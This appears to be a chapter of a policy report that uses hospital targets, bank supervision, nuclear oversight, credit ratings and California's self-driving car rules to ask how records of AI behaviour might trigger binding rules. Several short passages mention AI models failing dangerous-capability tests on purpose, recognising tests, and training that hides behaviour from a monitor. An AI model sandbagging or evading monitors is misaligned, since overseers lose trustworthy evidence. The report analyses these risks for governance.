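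Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls declines unevenly as response time increases. The altered records showed a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

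Other organisations met a target by making something else worse. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, so those ambulances could not respond to other emergencies. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

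Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the inquiries they reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had manipulated their figures. They also expected manipulation to spread, because honest managers who see others rewarded for false figures learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

When AI developers train a model against a monitor, the training can hide the behaviour the monitor was meant to show. This version of the problem has no close equivalent in hospitals.

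### The targets also worked

It would be easy to conclude that penalties simply ruin measures, but the waiting times for planned hospital treatment point the other way. England set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and lowered it in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a similar health service and set targets of its own, but attached no serious sanctions to them. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime:

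effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The subtraction removes any trend the two countries shared. By this estimate, England's regime cut the share of people on the list waiting more than six months by about 20%, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%.

A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008) by Propper, Sutton and colleagues, looked for the side effects that Bevan and Hood had described. It examined the waits of patients whom hospitals had treated. The average wait fell by 13 days, and the longest waits fell by much more. Hospitals treated more planned cases without treating fewer emergencies, and the researchers found no evidence that hospitals had moved patients up the list merely to meet the target.

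The researchers did find some manipulation. The target covered only patients on an "active" list, and hospitals suspended some patients from that list or removed them altogether. This did no harm on the quality measures they had.

The findings are compatible. Waits for planned treatment are fairly easy to define, almost everyone agreed that they were too long, and hospitals could shorten them by treating more people. An ambulance service records its own response times, and altering an entry is far easier than adding an ambulance. Penalties can therefore improve conduct while making the reported figures less trustworthy. Some distortion may be acceptable when a regulator mainly wants AI companies to fix a known fault, but not when it still needs accurate figures to find out how often the fault occurs.

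The comparison with Scotland cannot show how well publication works without penalties, because England both published each hospital's results and threatened hospital managers with penalties, while Scotland did neither. Some of England's improvement may have come from publicity alone.

Publishing records can also distort behaviour without any formal penalty. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were public. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a typical death rate of 2% expects two deaths. One more death would raise the rate to 3%, so the surgeon has a reason to turn away a patient who is likely to die, even if that patient has the most to gain from surgery. An AI company that publishes its agent's failure rate has a similar reason to give the agent only easy invoices.

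Bevan and Hood would keep targets, but they recommend independent audits of the data, in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check and when. Similarly, a speed camera deters drivers who know where it is but do not know whether it is switched on. These remedies make a penalised measure harder to manipulate, though Bevan and Hood do not expect them to eliminate manipulation.

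### Testing a measure before anyone depends on it

Publication lets people who did not create a measure check it against other evidence. In 2004/05 English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said so in an independent survey. Other researchers compared hospitals' star ratings with the quality of adult critical care and found no relationship, so a hospital could earn three stars while providing poor care in a particular service. Both comparisons came after managers' jobs already depended on the figures.

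Denmark learned from its reports, without punishing anyone, that aircraft were repeatedly entering runways without permission. Analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and reports of such incidents involving private aircraft fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. The fall is more likely to reflect a real improvement than a reluctance to report, because overall reporting stayed high in those years.

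A trial without penalties would probably have exposed the errors in Michigan's fraud software just as well. The unemployment agency could have let the software flag cases for a month without acting on them, then asked staff to investigate 20 at random. If 85% of findings would fail such an investigation, as in the agency's later review, the chance that more than half of the 20 would have failed is about 99.97%. The agency could have discovered the problem with a few weeks' work, without making tens of thousands of accusations. To investigate the cases, staff would have needed weekly wage figures from employers instead of the averaged ones.

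The learning argument has an important weakness, which Bevan and Hood illustrate with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later inquiry found that a statistical check on deaths in doctors' practices, applied to old data, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman could apparently stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about the check, he would probably have kept deaths in his practice below its threshold, and the check would have cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

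A trial without consequences shows how often a measure is wrong when nobody has a reason to evade it, but not how the measure will perform once a company's licence depends on the result. A successful trial is therefore good evidence of a low false alarm rate, but weaker evidence of a high detection rate. Anyone who later attaches a penalty to the measure has to keep checking it against independent data.

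Learning also takes time, during which harmful conduct continues, and some measures provide very little information, such as the counts of human takeovers that California collected from self-driving car companies and later abandoned. Learning also conflicts with candour, because confidentiality encourages people to report openly but prevents outsiders from testing the reports. As a compromise, aviation protects the raw reports, publishes summaries and requires full public reports only on accidents, which are difficult to conceal anyway.

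### When a score becomes the decision

A published record can have binding effects even without an attached rule, contrary to what all three arguments assume. Customers can cancel contracts because of it, insurers can refuse cover, and opponents can use it in court. Financial regulators even wrote credit ratings into their rules, although the agencies presented them as opinions. Where a record has such effects, an assurance-only design may merely hide who is making the decision.

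The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96%, and described its method in general terms. It would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

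Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, but a bank had refused the loan, so the judges had to determine whether the score was itself a decision.

They ruled that it was, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Since the score largely determined the outcome, producing it already affected the applicant significantly.

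The judges also reasoned that under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, because it would not have made a decision. The applicant would still have a right to an explanation, but the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The ruling did not ban credit scores. Article 22 permits automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Those safeguards must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

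*To Score Is to Decide* (2023), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, points out a practical difficulty with the test. One bank may treat a score as decisive while another uses it as one factor among many, so the same score is a decision for the first bank but not the second. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but it may not know then how its clients will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision.

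Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026), which criticises the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, says it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The law firm Noerr reported in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that the Commission and the member states were still far apart on the wider package of data law changes in June 2026.

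The judgment protects people, so neither the purchasing agent nor its owner could rely on it if an insurer refused cover because of the agent's alarm log. But its reasoning applies well beyond credit. Whether a record is only information depends on how readers use it, whatever its publisher intended. A clerk who approves every alarm gives the monitor control over payments, much as a bank that follows every score gives SCHUFA control over loans.

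Defenders of publication can answer that readers who judge a record independently are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose three insurers each assess the agent's log independently, and each wrongly rejects a sound agent 10% of the time. All three will reject it only 0.1% of the time, so the company can nearly always find cover. If all three follow the same published score, which is wrong 10% of the time, the company will find no cover in 10% of cases. Publication without penalties keeps this advantage only while readers have enough detail to reach their own conclusions. Publishing the underlying alarms, the company's definition of a violation and its corrections makes independent judgement much easier than publishing a single score, though customers in a hurry may still look only at the score.

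## Why make behavioural evidence binding?

Publishing a record of an AI system's behaviour doesn't require anyone to act on it. Supporters of binding rules give four reasons to require action: known problems otherwise go unanswered, officials who decide case by case come under pressure to wait, automatic systems act faster than reviewers, and companies can predict what a fixed rule will do. Banking, nuclear power and credit ratings provide decades of evidence on all four.

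### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew over $40 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

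The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, was SVB's main federal supervisor. In a review of its own conduct, the Fed blamed the bank's managers first but admitted that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023).

From 2019 the Fed issued 54 formal findings that required Silicon Valley Bank to fix faults, and 31 were still open when it failed. Six of the findings, issued in November 2021, concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, examiners found that the bank's stress test, a calculation of how much cash would leave in a crisis, relied on unsuitable assumptions, and they considered its emergency funding plan unrealistic. In May 2022 they added three serious findings about the board, risk management and internal audit.

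The bank's ratings barely reflected this until August 2022, when supervisors lowered its governance grade to "Deficient-1". That grade creates a presumption of informal enforcement action, so supervisors began to draft a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about what the bank must fix. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later. The Federal Reserve found that it was delayed because several agencies had to review it and because supervisors waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

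Meanwhile, the bank's cash position looked worse. At the end of August 2022, its revised stress test showed that it would be about $18 billion short of the cash it needed in a 30-day crisis. A month later, the 90-day shortfall was about $23 billion. Supervisors still considered its cash position adequate.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined why nobody escalated sooner. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) points to the Fed's procedures. They listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number and importance of open findings, but did not specify how many findings were too many or which ones were important. Fed officials told GAO that SVB had three times as many findings as the average bank in its supervisory group.

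GAO also looked at Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB. Its supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), first made several recommendations about liquidity in 2018 that were still open in 2023. The FDIC took enforcement action the day before the bank failed. In August 2023, it adopted guidance that requires examiners to consider enforcement if a serious finding is still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. GAO calculated that this guidance would have required examiners to consider enforcement against Signature as early as 2019, although they could still have decided against it.

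Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, disputed part of this history in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings addressed SVB's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The Fed's own list includes six findings on liquidity and one on interest-rate models. But in those findings supervisors criticised how the bank measured and managed its risks and did not tell it that it had too little cash, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Bowman is right, a rule that forced supervisors to follow up every finding would have made them act sooner, but possibly on the wrong problem.

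### Pressure to wait

In November 2021 the supervisory team considered giving SVB the "Deficient-1" grade, but did not do so until nine months later. The team held back because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and it wanted more evidence. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they had also warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

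Starling Advisory Group, which the Fed hired for a new review, also found that some of the staff believed it was safer not to act unless they were certain they were right, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). That belief is understandable, because an official who acts against a healthy bank has made a visible mistake, while one who waits can usually share the blame with many others.

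The reviews disagree about where the pressure came from. The 2023 review partly blamed a 2018 law that loosened bank regulation, along with the policies that followed it. Starling's second interim review blamed the division of authority between the Fed's board and its regional banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Starling did not blame the law or any directive from Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleges that the firm has a conflict of interest because Quarles chaired another of its reports.

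The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If officials were confused about who decides, an advisory design with one clear decision-maker might be enough. The Fed has chosen this course. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes its reorganisation of supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader. But if officials waited because waiting felt safer, a single leader may wait too. GAO's recommendation of measurable criteria addresses that problem better, because an official who must explain inaction can no longer treat it as the safe choice.

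SVB also shows how a rule can fail to bind. The presumption of enforcement had no deadline, and it depended on a grade that officials could postpone. SVB was also legally required, from July 2022, to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress, and it apparently did not. Its managers and supervisors called the gap an "operational shortfall", and nobody treated it as a violation. When a rule fixes the consequence but leaves the assessment open, officials under pressure to wait may delay the assessment instead.

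A rule protects against pressure only if the people under pressure cannot repeal it. A company can drop a rule it set for itself, as some AI developers did with their commitments to pause, but it cannot drop one that Parliament or a regulator enforces.

### When a reviewer is too slow

Supervisors spent months drafting a memorandum for SVB, but a run drained the bank's cash in a day. Hewlett (2023), who headed California's financial regulator, testified that customers had started withdrawing $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, within 24 hours. By that evening the bank's cash balance was almost $1 billion below zero.

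An automatic rule that reacted to the withdrawals would not have saved the bank, however, because by then the only measure left was to close it. Speed helps when a quick action leads to a safe state, and nuclear reactors have something close to one. If pressure, power or another measurement crosses a set limit, the reactor's protection system drives the control rods into the core within seconds, without waiting for operators to agree, and this stops the chain reaction. The reactor still needs cooling afterwards, but the most urgent danger has passed and people have time to investigate.

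The invoice-paying agent is more like a reactor than a bank in this respect, because the company can hold a suspicious payment with little harm. Large decisions about a company's licence seldom need to be made that quickly, and regulators with discretion can sometimes act quickly anyway. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company, about three weeks after a crash in October 2023.

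### Knowing what will follow

A company that knows what will follow from a bad result can prepare for it, and can expect its competitors to be treated the same way. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, makes this case in a report that GAO cites. It argues that rules secure a minimum level of compliance and make supervisors' actions predictable, while discretion lets supervisors deal with dangers that no rule covers.

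Fed officials told GAO that more specific criteria would leave examiners too little room to respond to each bank's circumstances and to new risks. FDIC officials saw benefits in more triggers but warned that the next crisis may have different warning signs from the last. Both objections are fair, but they do not explain why supervisors took so little action against SVB when they had wide discretion. A rule can require a minimum response and still allow examiners to do more.

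A more serious problem is that predictable rules are easier to evade. In April 2022 SVB began assuming that depositors would stay longer, which reduced its measured interest-rate risk without changing what it owned or owed. In October it changed two assumptions in its stress test. One change cut the cash it appeared to need in a 30-day crisis by about $8 billion, and the other cut it by about $5 billion. The shortfall at the end of August had been about $18 billion. The Fed's reviewers could not establish why managers changed the stress test, but they considered the changes an inappropriate way to get back within limits. Similarly, some English hospitals altered their lists in response to the same predictable rules that had led hospitals to treat more patients.

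### A rule for failing banks

American banks were already under a binding rule, *prompt corrective action*, when SVB failed. Congress created it in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. The rule is based on a bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators measure capital in several ways, including common equity (mainly shares and retained profits) as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and a simpler leverage ratio that doesn't weight assets by risk.

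| Category | Common equity | Total capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | 10% or more | 5% or more | none |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% or more | 8% or more | 4% or more | limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | below 4.5% | below 8% | below 4% | a plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 3% | below 6% | below 3% | stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
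| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | usually a receiver within 90 days |

A bank has to meet every ratio to stay in the upper two categories. It falls into the lowest category if its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less. Regulators keep some choice, especially over which of the stronger measures to use, but they cannot leave a bank with almost no capital open indefinitely.

The rule triggered no action against SVB, whose parent company had a common equity ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, almost twice the level required for the top category. Signature's ratio was 10%. Resolving the two banks cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

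A bank's capital falls late because, under accounting rules, banks record many losses late. If a bank says it will hold a bond until it matures, a fall in the bond's market price does not reduce the bank's regulatory capital. SVB's losses therefore stayed out of its capital ratio until customers wanted their money back and the bank had to consider selling its bonds. SVB's apparent financial strength also reassured supervisors, who treated it as offsetting the weaknesses they had found in the bank's management.

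GAO has made this criticism since the 1990s. In 2011 it asked regulators to consider triggers not based on capital, and they decided not to recommend any to Congress. A 2010 law also required the Fed to set early warning standards for large banks. The Fed proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on signs such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management.

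Such triggers are harder to write than GAO's recommendation suggests. A rule requiring enforcement once a bank had 20 open findings would have caught SVB, but many of SVB's 31 findings concerned matters such as computer access and data security, which had little to do with its failure. The rule would also have given examiners a reason to stop at 19. The stress-test shortfall was much more relevant to the danger and appeared at least six months before the run, but the bank chose the test's assumptions. A trigger based on the shortfall would have required the supervisor to set them.

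### How the nuclear regulator uses colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more graduated system for power plants, the *Reactor Oversight Process*, which it introduced in 2000. Its future form is uncertain. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise the process to reduce unnecessary burdens, and final rules and guidance were due in November 2026. The description below covers the process as it stood when the order was issued.

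It uses performance indicators that plant operators report every quarter and findings that the NRC's inspectors record. Each indicator and finding is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing safety significance.

One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns, known as scrams. To compare plants fairly, the NRC adjusts the count to 7,000 hours of operation:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past year × 7,000 / hours of operation

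The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor with four scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5, so its indicator is white.

For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much a fault raised the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is green. White extends to one in 100,000, yellow to one in 10,000, and anything higher is red.

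A table called the *action matrix* then determines how closely the NRC watches the plant. A plant with only green results is in the first column and gets routine inspections. If the reactor with four scrams started there, its white indicator moves it to the second column, where the operator must identify the cause and the NRC does an extra inspection to check the operator's answer. Suppose inspectors then discover that an emergency pump had been broken for weeks, and estimate that this raised the yearly risk by three in 100,000. That finding is yellow, so the plant moves to the third column and gets a broader inspection.

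Another yellow finding, or a single red one, would put the plant in the fourth column, where the NRC examines the whole organisation and usually obtains formal commitments or issues orders. Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama was moved to this column in 2011, after a valve failure in an emergency cooling system led to a red finding. The fifth column is for unacceptable performance, and the NRC does not allow plants in it to run.

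Most of the judgement happens before the colour is final. Inspectors have to estimate how long the pump was broken and whether staff could have repaired it in time. If better information cut the estimated risk from 3 in 100,000 to 0.9 in 100,000, the finding would be white and the plant would avoid the third column. The operator can challenge the estimate at a conference before the NRC decides. Senior NRC managers can also depart from the matrix if they record their reasons. The fifth column has no numerical threshold.

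The early consequences are mostly extra inspections, so a mistaken white result takes some of the operator's time and money but does not close the plant. The inspections also produce better evidence for the next decision. Michigan's fraud software imposed heavy penalties without any such investigation.

A plant can have good colours and still have a serious safety problem. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was in the best column in 2002 when workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of its reactor. No indicator measured corrosion there. Counting scrams also gives operators who want a low number a reason to hesitate before shutting a reactor down by hand. The matrix makes the NRC respond to problems it has measured, so it depends on inspectors to look for the others.

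### When opinions became rules

Credit ratings are the best argument against binding rules. John Moody started publishing ratings of American railway bonds in 1909, as opinions that investors could buy or ignore. In 1936 a federal regulator barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings from agencies it recognised to set capital requirements for securities brokers. Later rules for insurers, money market funds and banks in many countries also used ratings. The agencies continued to call their ratings opinions and claimed free speech protection for them in American courts.

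Once rules referred to ratings, a small change of opinion could force a large response. The Basel II standards, an international agreement on bank capital, show how. Under their simpler method, a bank holding $100 million of a securitisation (a bond backed by a pool of loans) needed

capital = 8% × risk weight × $100 million

The risk weight was 100% for a rating of BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and 350% for BB+, one step lower. That downgrade therefore raised the capital requirement from $8 million to $28 million. Below BB−, the bank needed capital for the full $100 million. Regulators call these jumps *cliff effects*. Every bank using the same method faced the same jump on the same day, so they all had a reason to sell at once. Forced sales push prices down, which causes losses for other holders and can lead to more downgrades.

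Private contracts also tied obligations to credit ratings. When rating agencies downgraded the insurer AIG on 15 September 2008, its contracts allowed trading partners to demand billions of dollars in collateral. The Fed had to rescue AIG the next day.

Rules based on ratings also gave investors less reason to check the bonds themselves. A bank needed only $1.6 million of capital for $100 million of AAA-rated securitisations. The requirement stayed the same even if the bank's own analysts thought the bonds were riskier than their rating implied, so the analysts' work could only persuade the bank to give up a profitable investment. The companies that issued the bonds chose and paid the agencies, and needed a high rating to sell to regulated buyers, so an agency could earn fees from a rating even if nobody believed it. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of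 the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

Governments then tried to undo the link. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their rules and replace references to credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published principles with the same aim. The Board wanted authorities to remove ratings from laws and standards where they could, and banks and investors to make their own assessments.

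Binding ratings had advantages that some of their replacements lack. Since 2013 American national banks have had to determine for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments, with a low risk of default. This requirement encourages banks to check, but it is harder to enforce than a letter grade, and a small bank may not have analysts who can do the assessment well. For securitisations, American regulators replaced ratings with another binding indicator, a formula that they controlled and that was based on the underlying loans. Under the Basel standards, countries can still use ratings if they want to, but banks are expected to do their own checks as well. Section 939A also did not stop private funds and contracts from using ratings.

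### Which AI measures could support a rule?

These cases suggest three requirements for an indicator. It must change early enough for a response to help, be hard for the people it affects to manipulate, and be closely tied to the harm. Bank capital is tied to the harm but changes too late. SVB's stress test was early and relevant, but the bank could alter it. Ratings on mortgage securities were late, and issuers could shop around for them. The scram rate is prompt and easy to verify, but a scram is only loosely related to a serious accident. That is a good reason for the NRC to respond with an inspection rather than a shutdown.

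Among AI measures, a confirmed unauthorised action comes closest to meeting all three. If the purchasing agent pays 86,400 against a limit of 50,000, the bank's own list of payments shows it within a day, and neither the agent nor its developer can edit that list. The payment is the kind of harm the company wants to prevent, and a rule that immediately lowers the limit can prevent the next one. Unexpected network traffic from a model in a laboratory has similar advantages if a separate security team records it. However, this kind of trigger works only after the first violation, so it is inadequate where one failure could be catastrophic.

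Overdue repairs would also work well as a measure. An outside assessor who finds a serious fault can set a deadline for fixing it, and a missed deadline is hard to dispute. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, findings about its liquidity had been unresolved for 16 months. The measure depends on the assessor, not the company, deciding when the fault is fixed, and on someone having correctly judged the fault to be serious.

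A change of model is easy to verify with a software hash and happens before any harm does. It is only weakly related to harm, since the new model may be safer, but it is a good reason to require new tests before the new model gets the old one's permissions.

Test scores are harder to use, because a model may recognise the test and a developer can choose easy tests or train on similar ones, much as SVB chose its own assumptions. Bad results in tests of conduct are still more reliable than good ones. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model can get a favourable result, which is a low score, by failing on purpose. If an outside evaluator chose the tests and kept them secret, bad results could reasonably trigger a rule, but good results would still need support from other evidence.

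Raw alarms and companies' own incident counts are the weakest candidates for triggering binding decisions. Alarms are prompt but too often false, and a rule that penalised high incident counts would reward companies that stopped looking for incidents.

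## How did California change its use of self-driving car records?

For about a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars as well as human drivers, required companies testing these cars to count *disengagements*, the moments when automated driving was switched off, and report them yearly. The DMV published the counts but attached no penalty to them. In April 2026, it dropped this requirement, began collecting other data and adopted rules that let it restrict a company's cars without taking them all off the road. Less than seven months later, it barred Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, from driverless driving on freeways.

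### Why the old count misled

The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, explains that the old definition of a disengagement covered both failures of the technology and moments when safety required the test driver to take over. The second category depended on the driver's judgement.

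Suppose two companies test identical cars for 10,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over five times. The first company reports 200 miles per disengagement (driver takeover) and the second reports 2,000, although the second ran the more dangerous tests. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easy roads.

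The count also left out a lot of the driving that affected the public. Companies had to report disengagements when driving under a testing permit, but not in a commercial service run under a deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, the DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper. If two public bodies read the rule differently, companies probably did too. The change also suited the industry, which had asked for a narrower measure that excluded routine takeovers.

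### What companies report now

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
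| Miles driven | The total distance |

Companies report hard braking only for vehicles with a testing permit. The old rules required collision reports only from companies that were testing, but commercial services must now file them too.

Hard braking is a better measure than disengagements because it has a physical definition and a plausible link to harm. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the California State Assembly cites, and a car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Serious injuries are too rare for regulators to base quick decisions on them. Since 2021, companies across the United States had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

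The DMV can use the mileage figures to calculate rates. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The cars would have seemed to be getting worse if judged only by the number of accidents.

The new measures also have gaps. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives away by itself does not count as an immobilisation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news. The new count might still have missed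 many of that night's stops, because Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips.

Reports of system failures also have some of the old ambiguity, because the company decides whether a driver took over in response to a malfunction or as a precaution. A company could lower its hard-braking count by making its cars slower to brake, so the DMV needs to read that count alongside the collision reports.

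### When the only formal power was to stop a company

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to a company's violations only by suspending or revoking its permit. By June 2026 it had done so with two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its automated system shut down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which could make the software falsely detect that the car was in the wrong place. The fault affected three vehicles, and the federal regulator accepted Pony.ai's repair. California nevertheless stopped the company's driverless testing. It let Pony.ai return to the road in late 2022, but only with a safety driver in the car.

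The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in November 2021, then revoked its permit for testing with drivers in May 2022 because the company had not properly monitored its drivers' records. The Assembly's paper reverses the terms, describing the first action as a revocation and the later one as a suspension. The difference matters to a company because revocation ends a permit that suspension would leave in existence.

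Cruise, owned by General Motors, won approval in August 2023 to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The cut probably reduced the number of incidents, but each remaining car was as likely as before to mishandle an emergency.

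On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise was then accused of misrepresenting the crash to officials by pausing its video before the dragging. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, but Cruise could still test with a driver. The DMV's notice was a suspension, although the Assembly's paper calls it both a suspension and a revocation. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

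The DMV cited both the safety of the cars and the misrepresentation as grounds for suspending Cruise's permits. Other companies therefore could not tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had shown the whole video. If they concluded that the crash alone would have led to the suspension, the case gave them little reason to be candid about a crash of their own.

### The rules of April 2026

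The new rules formally took effect in stages after their adoption on 28 April 2026. They allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also limit road types and hours of operation, or require a person in the car. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV decides whether the data are good enough.

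This lets the DMV grade its response, but the design is mostly advisory. The American nuclear regulator's table links numerical results to levels of inspection. The California rules, as the Assembly's paper describes them, have no such table, so no set number of hard-braking events leads to a smaller fleet. The DMV may revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "unreasonable risk", but lawyers at the firm Covington note on the blog Inside Global Tech that the rules don't define the term.

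Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the DMV can act urgently when there is an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely unless the DMV restricts or stops operations before it can finish investigating. An even faster measure lets emergency officials close an area to self-driving cars by sending a message, after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

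The clearest binding rules apply before a company gets a permit. The company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and drive a minimum distance in each phase before it can start a driverless commercial service. The table also gives the rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate when a record shows no failures.

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Bound after that phase | Total miles before commercial service | Bound after both phases |
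|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 1 failure per 16,700 miles | 100,000 | 1 per 33,300 miles |
| Heavy (over 10,000 pounds) | 500,000 | 1 per 167,000 miles | 1,000,000 | 1 per 333,000 miles |

Heavy vehicles may complete up to four-fifths of each phase outside California. Low-speed vehicles, which cannot exceed 25 mph, need only 10,000 miles with a safety driver.

### What is a mileage rule good for?

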